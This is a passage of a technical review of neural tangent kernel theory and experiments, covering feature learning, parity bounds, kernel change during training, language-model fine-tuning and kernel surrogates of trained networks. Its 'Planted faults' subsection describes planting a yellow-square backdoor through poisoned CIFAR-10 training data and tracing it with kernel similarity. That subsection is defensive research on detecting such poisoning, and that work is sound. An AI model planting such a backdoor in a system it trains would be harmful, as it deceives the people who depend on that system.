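Yang and Hu (2021), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this to deep networks. They considered every way of scaling the layers, the initial weights and the learning rate by powers of the width. They proved that if training is stable and the function changes at all, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. They also identified the scaling, named the maximal update parametrisation, that lets every layer learn as much as possible without making training unstable. On a word-embedding task and a few-shot image task, the infinite-width limit under this scaling did better than the tangent kernel.

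For networks with one hidden layer, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) orders these cases by the size of the initial weights. Very large weights give the kernel regime, and intermediate weights give the mean-field or maximal update regime. With very small weights, nearly all neurons start dormant. Their weights slowly align with the network's remaining error until one neuron grows large enough to affect the output, and the loss drops suddenly. The other dormant neurons then align with the new error. On modular addition, the task of adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, Kunin and colleagues show that such a network learns Fourier components one at a time, from largest to smallest. The two-input example above is a small diagonal linear network, and they prove that this account becomes exact for such networks as the initial weights go to zero.

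### A task that fixed kernels cannot learn efficiently

Pleiss and Cunningham cite several proofs that learned features can be exponentially more efficient than the fixed features of a kernel. One of the simplest arguments uses parity functions. The input is d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner does not know which k bits matter, so there are N = d!/(k!(d − k)!) possible targets.

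**Theorem.** Take any m functions of the input, chosen without knowing the target. For each target, find the weighted sum of these functions with the smallest mean squared error over all inputs. Averaged over the N targets, that error is at least 1 − m/N.

Unless m is a sizeable fraction of N, the best weighted sum is barely more accurate than always predicting 0, which has an error of 1.

The proof again uses projection. The product of two different parities is another parity, which averages to zero over all inputs, so the N targets are orthogonal, and each has length 1. Let g₁, …, g_k, with k ≤ m, be an orthonormal basis for the span of the m chosen functions. The best weighted sum for a target χ is its projection onto this span, and its error is 1 − Σⱼ⟨gⱼ, χ⟩². For each gⱼ, the sum of ⟨gⱼ, χ⟩² over all N targets is at most 1, because gⱼ has length 1 and the targets are orthonormal. The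 total over all gⱼ is therefore at most m, or m/N per target on average.

For a kernel machine trained on n examples, the m functions are k(·, x₁), …, k(·, xₙ). If the choice of training inputs does not depend on the target, the bound is 1 − n/N, even when the kernel's feature vectors are infinitely long. With d = 100 and k = 5, there are N = 75,287,520 targets, so after a million examples the average error of any kernel machine with a fixed kernel is still at least about 0.987.

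The theorem bounds the average error over targets, so a kernel can still do very well on one target if its designer knows that target in advance. The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network, however, treats all input bits alike. With random training inputs, its expected error is therefore the same for every target, and the bound applies to each one.

In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) proved that gradient descent can do better when the number k of relevant bits is odd and the inputs come from a particular mixture. Half the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all equal and the rest are random. On those inputs the label equals each relevant bit, so every relevant bit is correlated with the label and no irrelevant bit is. Because of this correlation, the early gradient steps increase the weights on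 the relevant bits, and the output layer then only has to fit a function of k bits. A model with m fixed features cannot adapt its features to the correlation. Because half the inputs are uniform, its average error is at least half the bound in the theorem.

Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that, on purely uniform inputs, standard mini-batch training can learn the product of two of the d input bits from a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. There are d(d − 1)/2 such products, so a fixed kernel needs on the order of d² examples to reach a small squared error. Glasgow measures classification error instead, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the network's advantage grows with d.

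These results also constrain explanations. If a network reaches a small squared error on a typical parity from far fewer than N examples, its tangent kernel must have changed during training. Had the kernel stayed constant, the network would be its initial output plus a kernel machine, and the initial output adds only one function to the span. For the same reason, a surrogate with a fixed kernel cannot match the network when fitted to its outputs on the same number of inputs. The surrogate needs a kernel learned from the labels.

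## Measurements of how the kernel changes in real networks

Proofs show that wide networks can train with a nearly constant tangent kernel and that some tasks force the kernel to change, but these proofs don't cover most networks in use. For those networks, the kernel has to be computed. Researchers have done this at three points in training, and the results are easy to confuse. The initial kernel depends on the architecture and the random starting parameters, but not on the labels. An intermediate kernel, taken after some number of epochs (passes through the training data), also depends on what the network has learned so far. The after-kernel, taken at the end, depends on the whole run.

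### How to measure the change

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, treat two kernel matrices, K and K′, as long lists of numbers and take one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

kernel distance = 1 − Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / (‖K‖‖K′‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is 0 if the kernel has changed only in scale. For the network f(s, t) = a₁b₁s + a₂b₂t from the discussion of lazy training, the distance between the first and last kernels on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.26 from the small start and practically 0 from the large one. Dividing the distance between two nearby times by the time between them gives a kernel velocity.

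Another measure, alignment, compares the kernel with the list of labels y:

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖‖y‖²).

For the two training points with kernel matrix [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], the alignment is 0.95 if both labels are 1, and 0.32 if one is 1 and the other is −1. A kernel machine fits well-aligned labels quickly, but high alignment does not prove that a kernel's features help on new inputs. Alignment reaches its maximum of 1 when K is a multiple of yyᵀ, and for a network that fits its labels, the useless one-term kernel f(x)f(x′) equals yyᵀ on the training set.

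The most direct test is to train the network up to some epoch, replace it with its first-order approximation there, and finish training with that linearised model. Its test error shows how good the features were at that epoch. The result depends heavily on whether the linearised model keeps the network's current output as its starting function. A first-order approximation includes this function, so a model linearised at the end of training matches the network before any fitting. Some experimenters drop it, so the predictions come entirely from the kernel.

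### When the kernel changes fastest

Fort and colleagues trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. The kernel's velocity dropped sharply within two or three epochs and then held steady at a low level. Developers usually cut the learning rate late in training, which would also slow the kernel, but the pattern was the same in a run with a constant learning rate.

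The early change made the kernel much more useful. Linearising after three or four epochs instead of at initialisation cut the test error by at least a factor of three. Linearising somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 gave about the same error as training the full network for all 200 epochs. These linearised models kept the partly trained network's output as their starting function, so the kernel accounts for only part of the improvement.

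The infinite-width theorems assume small learning rates as well as large width. Fort and colleagues tested whether large steps explained the initial kernel's poor results by continuing training from each epoch at a very low learning rate, with both the full network and the linearised one. The full network still performed better when training continued from the first few epochs, so large steps were not the only reason. From later epochs, the gap between the two networks closed.

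They also copied the network partway through training and trained the copies on different random batches. Copies made in the first two or three epochs ended up in separate regions of low error, with a barrier of higher error on the straight line between their parameters, while copies made later ended up in the same region. The earlier the split, the further apart the copies' final kernels were. So even with the same data and starting parameters, the order of the batches in the first epochs affects the after-kernel, and a kernel explanation therefore applies to one training run.

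Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, disputed the idea that the kernel changes quickly at first and then slowly. They trained a small convolutional network on 64,000 images of dogs and horses and extracted the kernel at many points during training. They fitted each kernel to the whole training set without using the network's output as a starting function. The kernel's test error was flat for about 140 batches, or half an epoch, while the network behaved almost exactly like its linearised version. The error then fell along a roughly straight line, with error and time both on logarithmic axes, until the network had nearly fitted its data at epoch 32.

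A straight line on log-log axes is a power law. An error proportional to 1/√t, for example, halves between epochs 1 and 4 and takes until epoch 16 to halve again. On ordinary axes this looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one, although nothing special happens at epoch 4. Vyas and colleagues consider their results compatible with the earlier measurements and object only to the interpretation. Their argument works for the kernel's test error but fits the velocity less well, since under a power law the velocity would be expected to keep falling instead of levelling off. Under either interpretation, the kernel at epoch 3 is far better than the initial kernel and still well short of the after-kernel.

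### What the initial kernel predicts

A network's kernel can move away from its initial state during training while the initial kernel's influence remains visible. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) used CIFAR-10 images with artificial labels. Each eigenvector of the initial kernel matrix assigns a number to every image, and the sign of that number served as the label. A kernel machine learns patterns with large eigenvalues most easily, so taking the eigenvectors in order of decreasing eigenvalue gives tasks that get steadily harder for the initial kernel.

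As the eigenvalue shrank, the tasks also became harder for the networks. Test accuracy fell, and a ResNet18 needed more steps and moved its parameters further. Yet the linearised models were considerably more accurate than the networks on these tasks. On another series, in which the label depended on which side of a hyperplane the image lay, the initial kernel again ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, but the networks were much more accurate than the linearised models. The initial kernel can therefore predict which of two tasks will be harder for a network, but not how accurate the network will be or whether it will beat the kernel.

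On a more natural task, separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, the networks' advantage appeared mainly with larger training sets. With few examples, a network can fit the data without moving far from its starting parameters, so the linear approximation is more accurate.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also followed the kernel through training. In LeNet, an early convolutional network, the share of the label vector y that lay along the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors grew considerably. The kernel changed mostly in the direction of y. When they trained the network to predict the 500th eigenvector of the initial kernel, the kernel's alignment with that target grew far more than its alignment with any of the other first 1,000 eigenvectors, whose relative order hardly changed. Adding a multiple of yyᵀ to the kernel matrix would have much the same effect.

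Such a change speeds up fitting but does not always improve accuracy on new data. When the target was the 400th eigenvector, a model using the after-kernel of a ResNet18 fitted the training labels much faster than one using the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower, close to that of the network itself. Most of this drop in test accuracy already appeared with kernels taken just a few epochs into training. Earlier researchers had assumed that a kernel's growing alignment with the labels was good for generalisation, but whether it helps depends on the task. The after-kernel's low accuracy still counts in its favour as an explanation of the network, because the network also did badly on this task.

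### Kernels that align before the loss falls

If the kernel changes early enough, the final network can still be a kernel machine. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) describe a case they call silent alignment. The initial weights are very small, so both the output and the kernel start close to zero. The kernel changes shape while it is still too small to move the output much, and the loss stays almost flat. Afterwards the kernel keeps its shape and only grows, and the loss falls.

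The result is a kernel machine because growth in scale affects only the speed of training. If the kernel at time t is g(t)K, with K fixed, then measuring time in proportion to g turns the run into ordinary training with the constant kernel K. With squared error, the network ends at

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y,

up to an error of order σᴸ, where σ is the scale of the initial weights, L is the number of layers, and k(x) lists the after-kernel's values between x and the training inputs. Unlike the weights in Domingos's formula, K⁻¹y does not depend on the query.

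Atanasov and colleagues work this out for a linear network with two layers, f(x) = aᵀWx, whose tangent kernel is

k(x, x′) = xᵀ(WᵀW + ‖a‖²I)x′.

Let the labels be s⟨β, x⟩, where β has length 1, and let the inputs be whitened, meaning rescaled to vary equally in every direction. Early in training, W grows only along β, and the kernel approaches a multiple of xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′, which weights the direction β twice as heavily as any other. The kernel takes this form after a time of about 1/s, however small the initial weights are, but the loss starts to fall only at about (1/s)log(s/σ²). For s = 1 and σ = 0.01, these times are 1 and 9.2.

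Nonlinear networks behaved similarly on whitened data. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, the alignment settled at around time 50, before the loss began to fall at around time 300. Regression with the after-kernel closely reproduced the network's predictions on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. A larger residual network was trained on 100 whitened photographs with the Adam optimiser, and its predictions correlated strongly with those of its after-kernel.

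Real images are far from whitened. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so the data vary much more in some directions than in others, and the network learns different parts of the task at different times. On unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, the kernel was still changing shape as the loss fell, and the network deviated from a kernel machine that used the after-kernel. That machine was still a much better approximation to the network than one that used the initial kernel.

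The two-input network f(s, t) shows the same failure on a small scale. When it was trained from a small initialization, the ratio of its two kernel coefficients rose from 1 at the start to 14 when the output was halfway to the label, and to 20 at the end. This change is why refitting with the after-kernel did not reproduce the network's outputs. A developer who has saved checkpoints can test for silent alignment by checking whether the kernel distance to the after-kernel is already close to zero when the loss begins to fall.

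### How the error falls with more data

Comparisons of accuracy between networks and kernels had given mixed results by 2022. According to Atanasov and colleagues, a 2020 study of finite and infinite networks by Lee, Schoenholz and co-authors found that the advantage of learned features depends heavily on the task and the architecture. Vyas and colleagues argued that the results of such comparisons can reverse with the size of the dataset or the training settings, and that comparing how fast the errors fall as data are added is more informative. If the test error is proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples, a larger β means that the error falls faster as n grows.

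The measurements of β used dog and horse images from a generative model because the experiment required hundreds of thousands of them. The last column of the table follows from the exponent.

| Model | β | Growth in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10-fold |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26-fold |
| Initial kernel of the network | 0.185 | 42-fold |
| After-kernel from 16,000 images | 0.103 | 840-fold |
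| After-kernel from 64,000 images | 0.097 | 1,270-fold |

The network kept its lead when Vyas and colleagues raised the learning rate threefold (0.333), lowered it tenfold (0.262), removed momentum (0.310) or replaced mini-batches with the full dataset (0.294). Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of about 0.28. An infinitely wide network must match its kernel, so extreme width should eventually raise the network's error. With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell as its width increased, then rose towards the infinite-width kernel's error, while the error of its initial kernel fell towards the same value. The rise was clearer on a task with photographs of house numbers, with widths of up to 4,096.

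The after-kernels had low exponents, even though an after-kernel is usually the best of the three kernels, because they came from networks already trained on 16,000 or 64,000 labeled images. Such a kernel does well when fitted to only a few hundred examples, so it gains less from more. When fitted to 500 examples, the after-kernel kept improving as the network's own training set grew from 500 images to about a million. More data therefore kept improving the features throughout that range, rather than only the weights. The kernels that Vyas and colleagues extracted after 10 and 32 epochs also had worse exponents than the network.

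When the after-kernel came from a network trained on the same n images to which it was then fitted, however, its test error was close to the network's for every n, as others had found before. Fitting it to fresh images made little difference. The procedure uses labels twice, first in the ordinary nonlinear training that shapes the kernel and then in the regression that sets the weights, so this result doesn't prove that networks are kernel machines. As Courtois and colleagues observed, a network is a linear function of its own tangent features, so the after-kernel's function space already contains the trained network and the regression could hardly fail badly. A good after-kernel shows that training had already produced good features, but not how, and the regression weights don't identify which examples were responsible.

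### Fine-tuning language models

A fixed kernel is most promising as a description of fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a pretrained model to a new task with a little more training. The model starts close to a solution, and its initial kernel already contains learned features because it is the after-kernel of pretraining.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give a theoretical reason to expect lazy training when the fine-tuning task resembles the pretraining task. They studied masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. A prompt can turn classification into the same task. For example, a film review can be classified by adding "It was" and a blank, then comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They prove that if the pretrained model's error on the prompted task, before fine-tuning, approaches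 zero as width grows, then fine-tuning a wide model changes its output almost linearly and leaves its gradients almost fixed. The older method of adding a new, randomly initialised output layer does not meet this condition, because the initial errors are large at any width.

In their experiments they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an early and small language model, on 14 tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class and five random training sets for each size. They looked for three things:

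- Regression with the pretrained model's tangent kernel reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The linearised model achieves at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning brings.
- The average relative difference between the kernel's entries before and after fine-tuning is below 2.

The kernel consistently passed the performance test on 12 tasks, and 8 of those tasks consistently passed all three tests. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and ask readers to look at the underlying numbers. A model can pass even if half of the improvement is nonlinear and kernel entries change by more than their original size. The thresholds are strict enough to call the training roughly lazy, but far too loose to guarantee that the kernel predicts the effect of deleting one example.

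The table gives accuracies for some of the tasks, with 64 examples per class and ordinary gradient descent. It also lists what Malladi and colleagues find wrong with each prompt.

| Task | Fine-tuned | Kernel | Fault in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7% | 89.2% | None |
| MPQA (opinion of a short phrase) | 84.8% | 81.2% | Suits full sentences, but many inputs have one or two words |
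| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.7% | 60.4% | "Maybe" between the sentences is ungrammatical |
| SNLI (same question) | 77.3% | 65.5% | Same |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% | Only a colon, which says little about the task |

Prompts clearly matter, since on tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 without one. But the diagnoses in the last column came after the results, and some results do not fit the theory. The kernel did poorly on MNLI and SNLI, where the pretrained model was already well above chance, and did well on two similar tasks, QNLI and RTE, where the pretrained model was close to chance. If distance to a solution determined how well the kernel does, the opposite should happen. On a news classification task the kernel did well, but fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy, probably because the learning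 rate that gave the best accuracy was too large for the linear approximation to hold.

Adam also requires a different similarity score. Early in training its steps depend mostly on the signs of the gradients, which leads to

⟨∇f(x), sign(∇f(x′))⟩.

This is not symmetric, so it is not a kernel. Malladi and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that takes signs on both sides, but it made little difference on most tasks. Neither version covers long training. At about the same time, other theorists found that no kernel describes the later stages of large-batch training with Adam.

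The theory extends to low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B has only k columns and A only k rows. A starts at zero and B at random values. If G is the gradient of the output with respect to W, the gradient with respect to A is BᵀG, and the gradient with respect to B is zero at the start. The tangent kernel is therefore the inner product of randomly projected gradients, and random projections roughly preserve inner products. The relative error for one layer is of order 1/√k, about 10% for k = 100 and 35% for k = 8. If full fine-tuning is lazy and k is large enough, LoRA follows nearly the same kernel. The theorem does not explain why LoRA works when full fine-tuning is not lazy.

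Even when the approximation is good, the sum starts from the pretrained model's output and contains no pretraining examples. It therefore omits much of what determines the prediction on the sentiment tasks, where the pretrained model was already far better than chance.

### Do the kernel's main directions match known features?

All of these experiments compare errors or outputs. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) instead tests mechanism match by comparing the top eigenvectors of the after-kernel with features that a network is known to use. This comparison is possible for modular addition because other researchers have worked out how small networks solve it.

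The first network had one hidden layer with 512 units and a squaring activation, and learned to add two numbers a and b modulo 29. Networks of this kind compute waves such as cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29) in the first layer and combine them into waves in a + b and a − b in the second. Each of the four families (waves in a, b, a + b and a − b) has 28 waves, counting sines and cosines. The eigenvalues of the after-kernel formed two distinct blocks of 56, which is the number of waves in two families.

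Lin scored the overlap between a block and a family, with 28 as a perfect match. The first block scored 27.5 with the waves in a and also matched the waves in b. The second block scored 26.5 with the sum waves. A random set of directions scored 1.8, the score expected by chance for 56 directions among the 841 possible pairs of numbers.

The first block is weaker evidence of learning than its score suggests, because it matches just as well before training. The first layer's part of the kernel contains the factor ⟨x, x′⟩, which is zero unless two pairs share a number in the same position. At initialisation the kernel treats all 29 numbers roughly alike, and any kernel with that symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors. So the match follows from the architecture and the data encoding.

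The second block did depend on training. This network showed grokking, or delayed generalisation. It fitted its training data first, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped from near zero to 100% only between epochs 75 and 100. The second block's overlap with the sum waves was small at the start and rose fastest around epoch 75, as the jump began.

A one-layer transformer gave a stricter test because it uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed and so cannot be predicted from the architecture or the data. In the main run the frequencies were 1 and 12. Lin computed a separate kernel for each layer's parameters. The top five eigenvectors scored 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4 with one of the expected families at those frequencies, compared with about 0.1 for random directions. Four more seeds gave the same general pattern, but less clearly. In a run that reached only 67% test accuracy,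 the scores for the expected families were 3.4 to 5.5 out of 8.

Part of this success does not depend on gradients. Lin shows that the kernel for the transformer's last weight matrix is the inner product of the matrix's input activations. Apart from centring, the kernel's eigenvectors are therefore the principal components of those activations, which an analyst could find with ordinary principal component analysis (PCA). The same holds for the output matrix of the transformer's feed-forward block.

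Lin compared the kernel eigenvectors with PCA on a more realistic task, using Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model from Google. Lin took 1,024 short passages from a collection of simple children's stories and labelled each with grammatical features of the word the model predicted next, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. At each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 kernel eigenvectors and the top 25 principal components of the activations, chose the best direction for each feature on half of the passages, and scored it on the other half. The score is the probability that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

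The kernel scored higher than PCA on 13 of the 14 features, including nouns (0.994 against 0.964) and plurals (0.799 against 0.718). PCA scored higher on the third person (0.859 against 0.841). In three repetitions with new passages, PCA scored higher in 5 of 41 comparisons, not always on the same features.

The kernel consistently outperforms PCA, but mostly by a modest margin. The test suits the kernel because the features describe the word the model is about to predict, and the kernel consists of gradients of those predictions. The kernel also draws on the hidden units of each feed-forward block, whereas Lin applied PCA to the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Some of the difference in results could come from that choice rather than from the gradients. Lin also notes that the results are correlational, because nobody has yet altered the model along one of these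 directions to see whether its predictions change accordingly.

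## Tests that compare a kernel model with one trained network

So far, researchers have mostly compared the error rates of kernel models and networks. To stand in for a particular network, however, a kernel model has to match that network's output on each input, including its mistakes. Researchers can test this without retraining the network by fitting a kernel machine as a surrogate and comparing the two models' outputs on the same unseen inputs. They can also plant a known fault in the training data and check whether the explanation points to it.

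### Equal accuracy and high correlation

A network and its surrogate can be equally accurate and still classify many images differently. If each classifies 93% of test images correctly, they may misclassify the same 7%, or they may misclassify entirely different images and so disagree on 14%.

The same problem arises when the output is a number. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) studies a network that predicts a critical temperature of materials. In one comparison, the error was 2.11 kelvin for the network, 2.24 kelvin for regression with the after-kernel, and 21.7 kelvin for regression with the kernel from random initialisation. The large gap between the two kernels is good evidence that training produced the useful features. The small gap between the network and the after-kernel is weaker evidence that their predictions match, because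 one model could be 2 kelvin too high for a material where the other is 2 kelvin too low.

Two models with different error rates must disagree on some inputs, so unequal errors are more informative than equal ones. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared errors to question whether the infinite-width theorems describe real networks. When they added a layer to a network and updated the kernel to match, the network's prediction error and the kernel's did not change in the same way. A kernel that ignores training gave almost the same errors as the tangent kernel. These results are evidence against the kernel from the theory, but they do not count against an after-kernel.

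The usual Pearson correlation between the two models' outputs can be misleading. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, show why with a thought experiment. Two models classify inputs from two equally common classes, and each outputs 0 or 1 plus a little noise. Their errors and noise are independent. If each model is right 99% of the time, the Pearson correlation is about 0.96, only because both can tell the classes apart.

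Engel and colleagues prefer Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It takes every pair of inputs and checks whether both models put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

In the thought experiment, half of all pairs contain one input from each class, and the two models nearly always put these in the same order. In the other half, both inputs come from the same class and their order is random, so the models agree on about half of these pairs. They therefore agree on about three quarters of all pairs, which gives a τ of about 0.5.

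### A surrogate built from the trace tangent kernel

For a classifier with ten classes, the full tangent kernel gives each pair of inputs a ten-by-ten table of scores, one for each pair of outputs. For 50,000 training images, its matrix has 500,000 rows and as many columns. Engel and colleagues keep only the comparisons between the same output at both inputs, and add them up:

t(x, x′) = Σ_c ⟨∇f_c(x), ∇f_c(x′)⟩.

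Dividing t(x, x′) by √(t(x, x) t(x′, x′)) gives every input a similarity of 1 to itself. The result, the trace tangent kernel, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, each listing all ten gradients for one input. It is therefore a valid kernel, and its matrix is 100 times smaller than the full one. The division also stops training examples with very large gradients from dominating the sum.

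The surrogate gives class c the score

s_c(x) = b_c + Σᵢ a_{c,i} k(x, xᵢ),

and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The weights and constants come from minimising cross-entropy on the network's training set, with the true labels as targets. The network's outputs play no part in this fit, so the network affects the surrogate only through the kernel. Example i's attribution for class c is a_{c,i}k(x, xᵢ) plus an equal share of b_c. The attributions always add up to the surrogate's score. Whether they also explain the network depends on how well the two models agree.

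To measure this, Engel and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct class of each test input. The last column of the table is (1 + τ)/2, which is the share of pairs of test inputs that both models rank in the same order, if there are no ties.

| Network and task | Surrogate's accuracy minus network's (points) | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two digits | +0.03 | 0.708 | 85% |
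| Convolutional, two digits | −0.2 | 0.857 | 93% |
| Convolutional, two CIFAR-10 classes | −2.1 | 0.711 | 86% |
| Convolutional, two kinds of clothing | −2.2 | 0.882 | 94% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | −0.28 | 0.776 | 89% |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | 0.786 | 89% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | −0.4 | 0.700 | 85% |
| BERT-base, is a sentence grammatical? | −0.1 | 0.78 | 89% |

Each of the first four rows averages results over 100 networks, the BERT-base row averages over four, and each of the others describes a single network. Accuracy is a poor guide to agreement. The surrogate for the fully connected network had almost the same accuracy as the network but one of the lowest values of τ, while the surrogate for the clothing network lost the most accuracy and had the highest τ.

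Engel and colleagues describe these correlations as high, but that is hard to judge without a baseline. The 0.5 from the thought experiment applies when the score is the probability of one fixed class. If the score is the probability of the correct class, telling the classes apart does not itself raise the correlation, so independent models would have a lower correlation. A second network trained from another random start would be a more demanding baseline, because some inputs are hard for every model.

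Rank correlation also ignores the size of differences. A surrogate with much less confident probabilities would still score 1 if it kept the order, and swapping two inputs with probabilities of 0.9998 and 0.9999 lowers the score as much as swapping two with 0.1 and 0.9. Engel and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, usually S-shaped, that converts the surrogate's outputs into the network's. They fitted it on half of the test set and checked it on the other half. The curve can bring the surrogate's outputs closer to the network's, but if it isn't a straight line, the attributions add up to the surrogate's output before conversion rather than to the network's output.

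A third measure counts shared mistakes. It divides the number of inputs that both models assign to the same wrong class by the number that at least one of them gets wrong. For ResNet18 the ratio was 0.75. Given the two error rates, the surrogate must have repeated between 78% and 88% of the network's mistakes. That is far more than chance would produce, but in some cases the surrogate still explains a different decision from the one the network made. One test photograph shows a horse and its handler in front of a trailer. The network classified it as a horse, with truck a close second, but the surrogate classified it as a truck.

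Fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs instead of the labels reduced agreement for most kernels. With the trace kernel, τ fell from 0.78 to 0.44 for ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.50 for BERT-base. (The 0.81 comes from the comparison of kernels below and differs slightly from the 0.78 in the table above.) Engel and colleagues suggest that it helps if the surrogate solves the same optimisation problem as the network. But BERT-base was over 99% accurate on its training data, so both fits had nearly the same target classes. τ still dropped sharply, which suggests that it depends heavily on the details of the fit, not just on the kernel.

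### Comparing kernels

Engel and colleagues also fitted surrogates with five other kernels. The table gives τ for each. Its last two columns come from a network with a planted fault, which the next subsection describes.

| Kernel | ResNet18 | BERT-base | Faulty network, clean images | Faulty network, marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace tangent kernel | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Same, without the division | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
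| Same, with randomly projected gradients | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Projected gradient of the summed outputs | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Activations from many layers | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Last-layer activations | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

For ResNet18 and BERT-base, every surrogate's accuracy was within about 0.6 percentage points of the network's, so accuracy could not distinguish these kernels. The trace kernel was best by τ for both networks. The last-layer kernel, which is the cosine version of the kernel behind representer points, did noticeably worse. This is evidence that the earlier layers' gradients contain information about the network's confidence that the last layer's activations lack.

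The ranking depends on the measure, however. For BERT-base, the last-layer kernel had almost the lowest τ but the highest score of the six on shared mistakes, at 0.91, compared with 0.67 for the trace kernel. A user who wants to understand BERT-base's mistakes might reasonably choose the last-layer kernel.

The kernel built from summed outputs takes little compute because it needs only one gradient per input. But the sum of the logits has no effect on the softmax probabilities. The shortcut relies on the outputs having similar kernels, as they do in very wide networks. This may be why it did so badly on ResNet18.

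Computing the trace kernel took 389 GPU-hours for ResNet18 and 1,200 for BERT-base. Projecting each gradient onto 10,240 random directions, using software from the attribution method TRAK, cut this to about one hour for ResNet18 and 22 minutes for BERT-base, with little loss of agreement. Engel and colleagues recommend the projected version for networks with few outputs.

BERT-base is small by current standards, and evidence from larger models is less direct. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) replaces a fine-tuned model with its first-order approximation around the parameters where fine-tuning began. In several settings, the approximation's error was within 2% of the model's output, and the paper reports further checks on language models with up to 34 billion parameters. These results measure how closely a linearised model matches the outputs, but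 the approximation already includes the model's output before fine-tuning, so the kernel has to explain only the change. If fine-tuning changes an output by 5%, an error of 2% is 40% of that change. The kernel surrogates in the title are also different, because they compare subsets of the training data rather than inputs.

### Planted faults

The faulty network had a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker inserts through the training data. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square in a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled them as one target class. After training, the network assigned that class to test images with a yellow square, whatever else they showed.

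For every kernel except the one built from summed outputs, agreement was lower on marked test images than on clean ones. With the last-layer kernel, the surrogate's accuracy on marked images was 81 percentage points below the network's, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 81% of those images. Yet τ was still 0.45, so the rank correlation can be moderate even when the surrogate misses the backdoor almost completely.

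Engel and colleagues then tried to trace the backdoor to the poisoned training images. For each test image they found the five most similar training images, and flagged the test image if three of the five were poisoned. With five of the six kernels, over 99% of the flags were correct (precision) and over 99.9% of the marked images were flagged (recall). The last-layer kernel failed, with a reported precision of 1.65% and a recall of 50.61%. Those two figures cannot both be right if there were as many marked test images as clean ones, because precision would then be at least 34% even if every clean image were flagged. If the two figures were swapped, the kernel still failed, since only 1.65% of the marked images were flagged and about half of the flags were false.

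This comparison comes closer than the others to testing counterfactual accuracy, because the experimenters know that the backdoor comes from the poisoned images. But it only tests whether the kernel finds the right group of images, not whether it correctly measures how much each one matters. It also uses only the similarity scores, not the surrogate's weights. The kernel built from activations in many layers traced the backdoor almost perfectly, although its surrogate agreed poorly with the network on the same images. A user could trust this kernel to find poisoned data, but not to break a prediction down into contributions from individual training images.

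In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) propose a related test that leaves the labels unchanged. They add a fixed mark to some training images of one class, so that the network can use the mark as a shortcut. They then add it to test images of all the other classes and keep only those that the network now assigns to the marked class. For these images the network is probably relying on the mark, so a good explanation should rank a marked training image first. In their experiments, a random choice would succeed 3% of the time. Keeping only the images that the network assigns to the marked class is sensible, because otherwise the test would penalise a correct explanation of a network that had ignored the mark.

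### A few examples or thousands?

Engel and colleagues found that a kernel explanation can mislead when people look only at the few training examples with the largest contributions, as they usually do. In the ResNet18 predictions they examined, the contributions came from most of the data, with no small group of images dominating. The average contribution from each class lay within the middle half of that class's distribution.

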